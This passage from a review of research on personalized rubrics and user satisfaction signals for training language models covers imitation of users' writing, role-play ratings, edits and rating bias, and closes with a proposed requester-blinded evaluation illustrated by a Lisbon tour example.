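| Task | Person's own text | Best imitation | Difference | Difference before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 93.1% | 90.5% | 2.6 | 0.1 |
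| Reddit posts | 84.8% | 77.0% | 7.8 | −0.7 |
| News headlines | 83.2% | 81.4% | 1.8 | −1.2 |

The differences are small, possibly in part because the best imitations were close. Those imitations came from models trained on such texts, and plainer model-written versions passed only 22 to 33 percent of the time. The study has no comparison with a single general rubric, so it doesn't show what personalization added.

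Qiu and colleagues rightly point out that outside annotators can't see a user's true preferences, but their own method doesn't ask users either. It assumes that what people wrote is what they would want from a model, which may not be true. For example, someone may ask for help with a cover letter because they dislike how they write them. Past writing is also a better guide to the tone a user wants in a review than to the content they want in a walking tour.

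Ratings are more direct evidence. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, collected 5,133 turn-by-turn satisfaction ratings from five people who held role-play conversations with a model. From part of each person's history, a model wrote a rubric of what that person tended to reward and dislike. The researchers then checked whether the rubric put pairs of turns from new conversations in the same order as the person had, which guessing would do half the time.

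| Rubric | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | User 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 54.0% | 54.4% | 71.2% | 74.3% | 52.6% | 61.3% |
| General | 45.5% | 55.6% | 47.9% | 62.1% | 42.7% | 50.7% |

The personal rubric was 10.6 points better on average, and the general one was no better than guessing. This is the clearest published evidence that a general standard of quality can miss what a particular person enjoys. However, the personal rubric worked well for only two of the five people, and the second user's ratings fit the general rubric slightly better than the personal one. Role-play is also an unusually personal use of a model, so the gain may be smaller for less personal requests, such as those about spreadsheets.

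For these figures, the judge could also see the person's next message. Without that message, the averages fell to 55.1 percent for the personal rubric and 48.0 percent for the general one. A training reward normally has to score an answer before anyone has replied to it, so the lower figures are more relevant to training.

### Later messages and edits

*BoRP* (2026) turns the messages people send after an answer into a satisfaction score from 1 to 5, which takes no extra effort from them. Strong praise earns 5, a logical follow-up question 4, an unrelated new topic 3, signs of a struggle 2, and outright rejection 1. The middle of the scale is hard to interpret. If the Lisbon requester writes "And where can they sit down?", that is a logical follow-up, but it may also mean that the plan left out rest breaks. Someone who is fully satisfied may also leave without sending another message.

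Edits are more specific because they show what the person changed. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) had 30 people each work with a model on 20 assigned tasks, either writing research paper abstracts or making charts. A second model wrote an initial rubric for each task and revised it after every round, based on the person's edits, messages and changes to the plan. The person could also correct the rubric.

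When a model wrote the rubric from the task alone, the working model's first drafts met 98.3 percent of the criteria for abstracts and 88.7 percent for charts. Under the revised rubrics, the same drafts met only 82.3 and 66.4 percent. People then reworked these drafts, so the first scores were too high.

The comparison is partly circular, though. If someone changes a chart's title, the revised rubric gains a criterion about the title, and the first draft then fails it. A fairer test would use the revised rubric to predict which of two new drafts the person prefers. The final versions also still failed 5 to 11 percent of the revised criteria on average, so the revised rubrics weren't a perfect record of satisfaction. Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to limits on what the model could do and how much effort people could give.

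The study also roughly measured how personal such criteria are, counting a criterion as shared if more than 60 percent of the other rubrics for the same task covered it. About 70 percent of criteria were shared and 30 percent were personal. For example, some people wanted error bars and significance tests on their charts, while others cared more about how the code was written. A general rubric could in principle cover most of what these people wanted, but they were all doing the same assigned task. People who type the same request for different reasons might have less in common.

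Edits also contained information that messages did not. In one comparison, a model's first attempt met 66.4 percent of the chart criteria without any learning, 68.0 percent after learning from messages alone, and 75.6 percent after learning from messages, edits and other actions.

### Ratings that follow expectations

Asking people for a rating is simpler than interpreting their behavior, but a rating can reflect what they were told beforehand. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, 2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models. An introductory page either described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker model in the same family. Participants then used the model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

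Before starting, people who had read about a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read about a weaker one. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close. The quality of the finished work depended on the model people actually used, and the description had no significant effect on it.

The researchers then looked at what predicted the change in each person's ratings over the session. One rating scale covered usefulness and ease of use, and the other covered perceived intelligence. A coefficient of 0.5 means that a one-standard-deviation rise in the predictor went with a half-standard-deviation rise in the rating.

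| Predictor | Usefulness and ease | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Change in the person's confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither coefficient for quality was statistically significant. GPT-5 scored quality using a short rubric for each task, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.30 with human raters' scores. Such a noisy measure would make any real link between quality and satisfaction look weaker. People may also have valued things the rubric left out, which would be a fault in the rubric rather than in their ratings. The study can't separate these explanations.

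People also rated a model after a whole session rather than choosing between two answers. When both answers are unlabeled, what people have heard about a model can't bias their choice unless they recognize its style. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity or measuring people's expectations alongside their ratings.

### A test with the requester

No published study appears to combine a requester's own purpose, blinded ratings and a check of each criterion. A test that did so could work like this:

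1. Before seeing any answer, the requester writes a private note about what the answer is for. The rubric generator and the judge never see it.
2. The requester rates two answers in random order, without model names or rubric scores.
3. The requester reads the rubric, marks each criterion as wanted or unwanted, and adds any that are missing.
4. The requester decides whether each answer meets each criterion. Someone else checks the facts, such as whether a route has stairs.

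The order matters because reading the rubric first could influence the ratings. The note helps identify criteria drift. If a missing criterion appears in the note, the requester wanted it all along. Otherwise, reading the answers may have prompted it. Adding a few criteria from unrelated rubrics would show whether people mark everything as wanted.

Suppose two people type the same Lisbon request, and both get the usual four criteria with equal weights. The first person explains in a note that the parents hike every weekend and hope to see the castle. This person prefers a castle tour to one on flat ground, marks the criterion against steep hills as unwanted, and adds a criterion for visiting the castle.

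The second person mentions the knee surgery in their note and wants all four criteria met. They prefer a riverside tour that runs an hour too long to an Alfama tour that the judge gave full marks. The Alfama tour only advises the couple to "take breaks as needed", and it includes a staircase that the judge overlooked.

| Tour | Judge's score | Same criteria, corrected verdicts | Requester's criteria, corrected verdicts |
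|---|---|---|---|
| First person: castle (preferred) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| First person: flat | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Second person: riverside (preferred) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Second person: Alfama | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In both cases, the judge gives a higher score to the tour that the requester liked less. For the first person, correcting the judge's verdicts does not fix the ranking. The preferred tour scores higher only when the criteria change, so the rubric did not reflect what this person wanted. For the second person, correcting the verdicts is enough, so the rubric was sound but the judge applied it incorrectly.

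The remedy for the first error depends on whether a careful reader could have inferred the missing criterion from the request. If so, a better generator might find it. If the criterion appears only in the private note, as the castle does here, the system would have to ask the requester.

Some pairs would still be in the wrong order after both corrections. The weights might be wrong, or the requester's rating might be unreliable. Asking for a second rating a few days later would help detect an unreliable rating. Asking again after the trip would be better, because the requester would know whether the café was open. Four hundred pairs from different requesters would be enough to estimate a match rate of 60 percent with a margin of error of about 5 points, but estimating how often each kind of error occurs would take more pairs.
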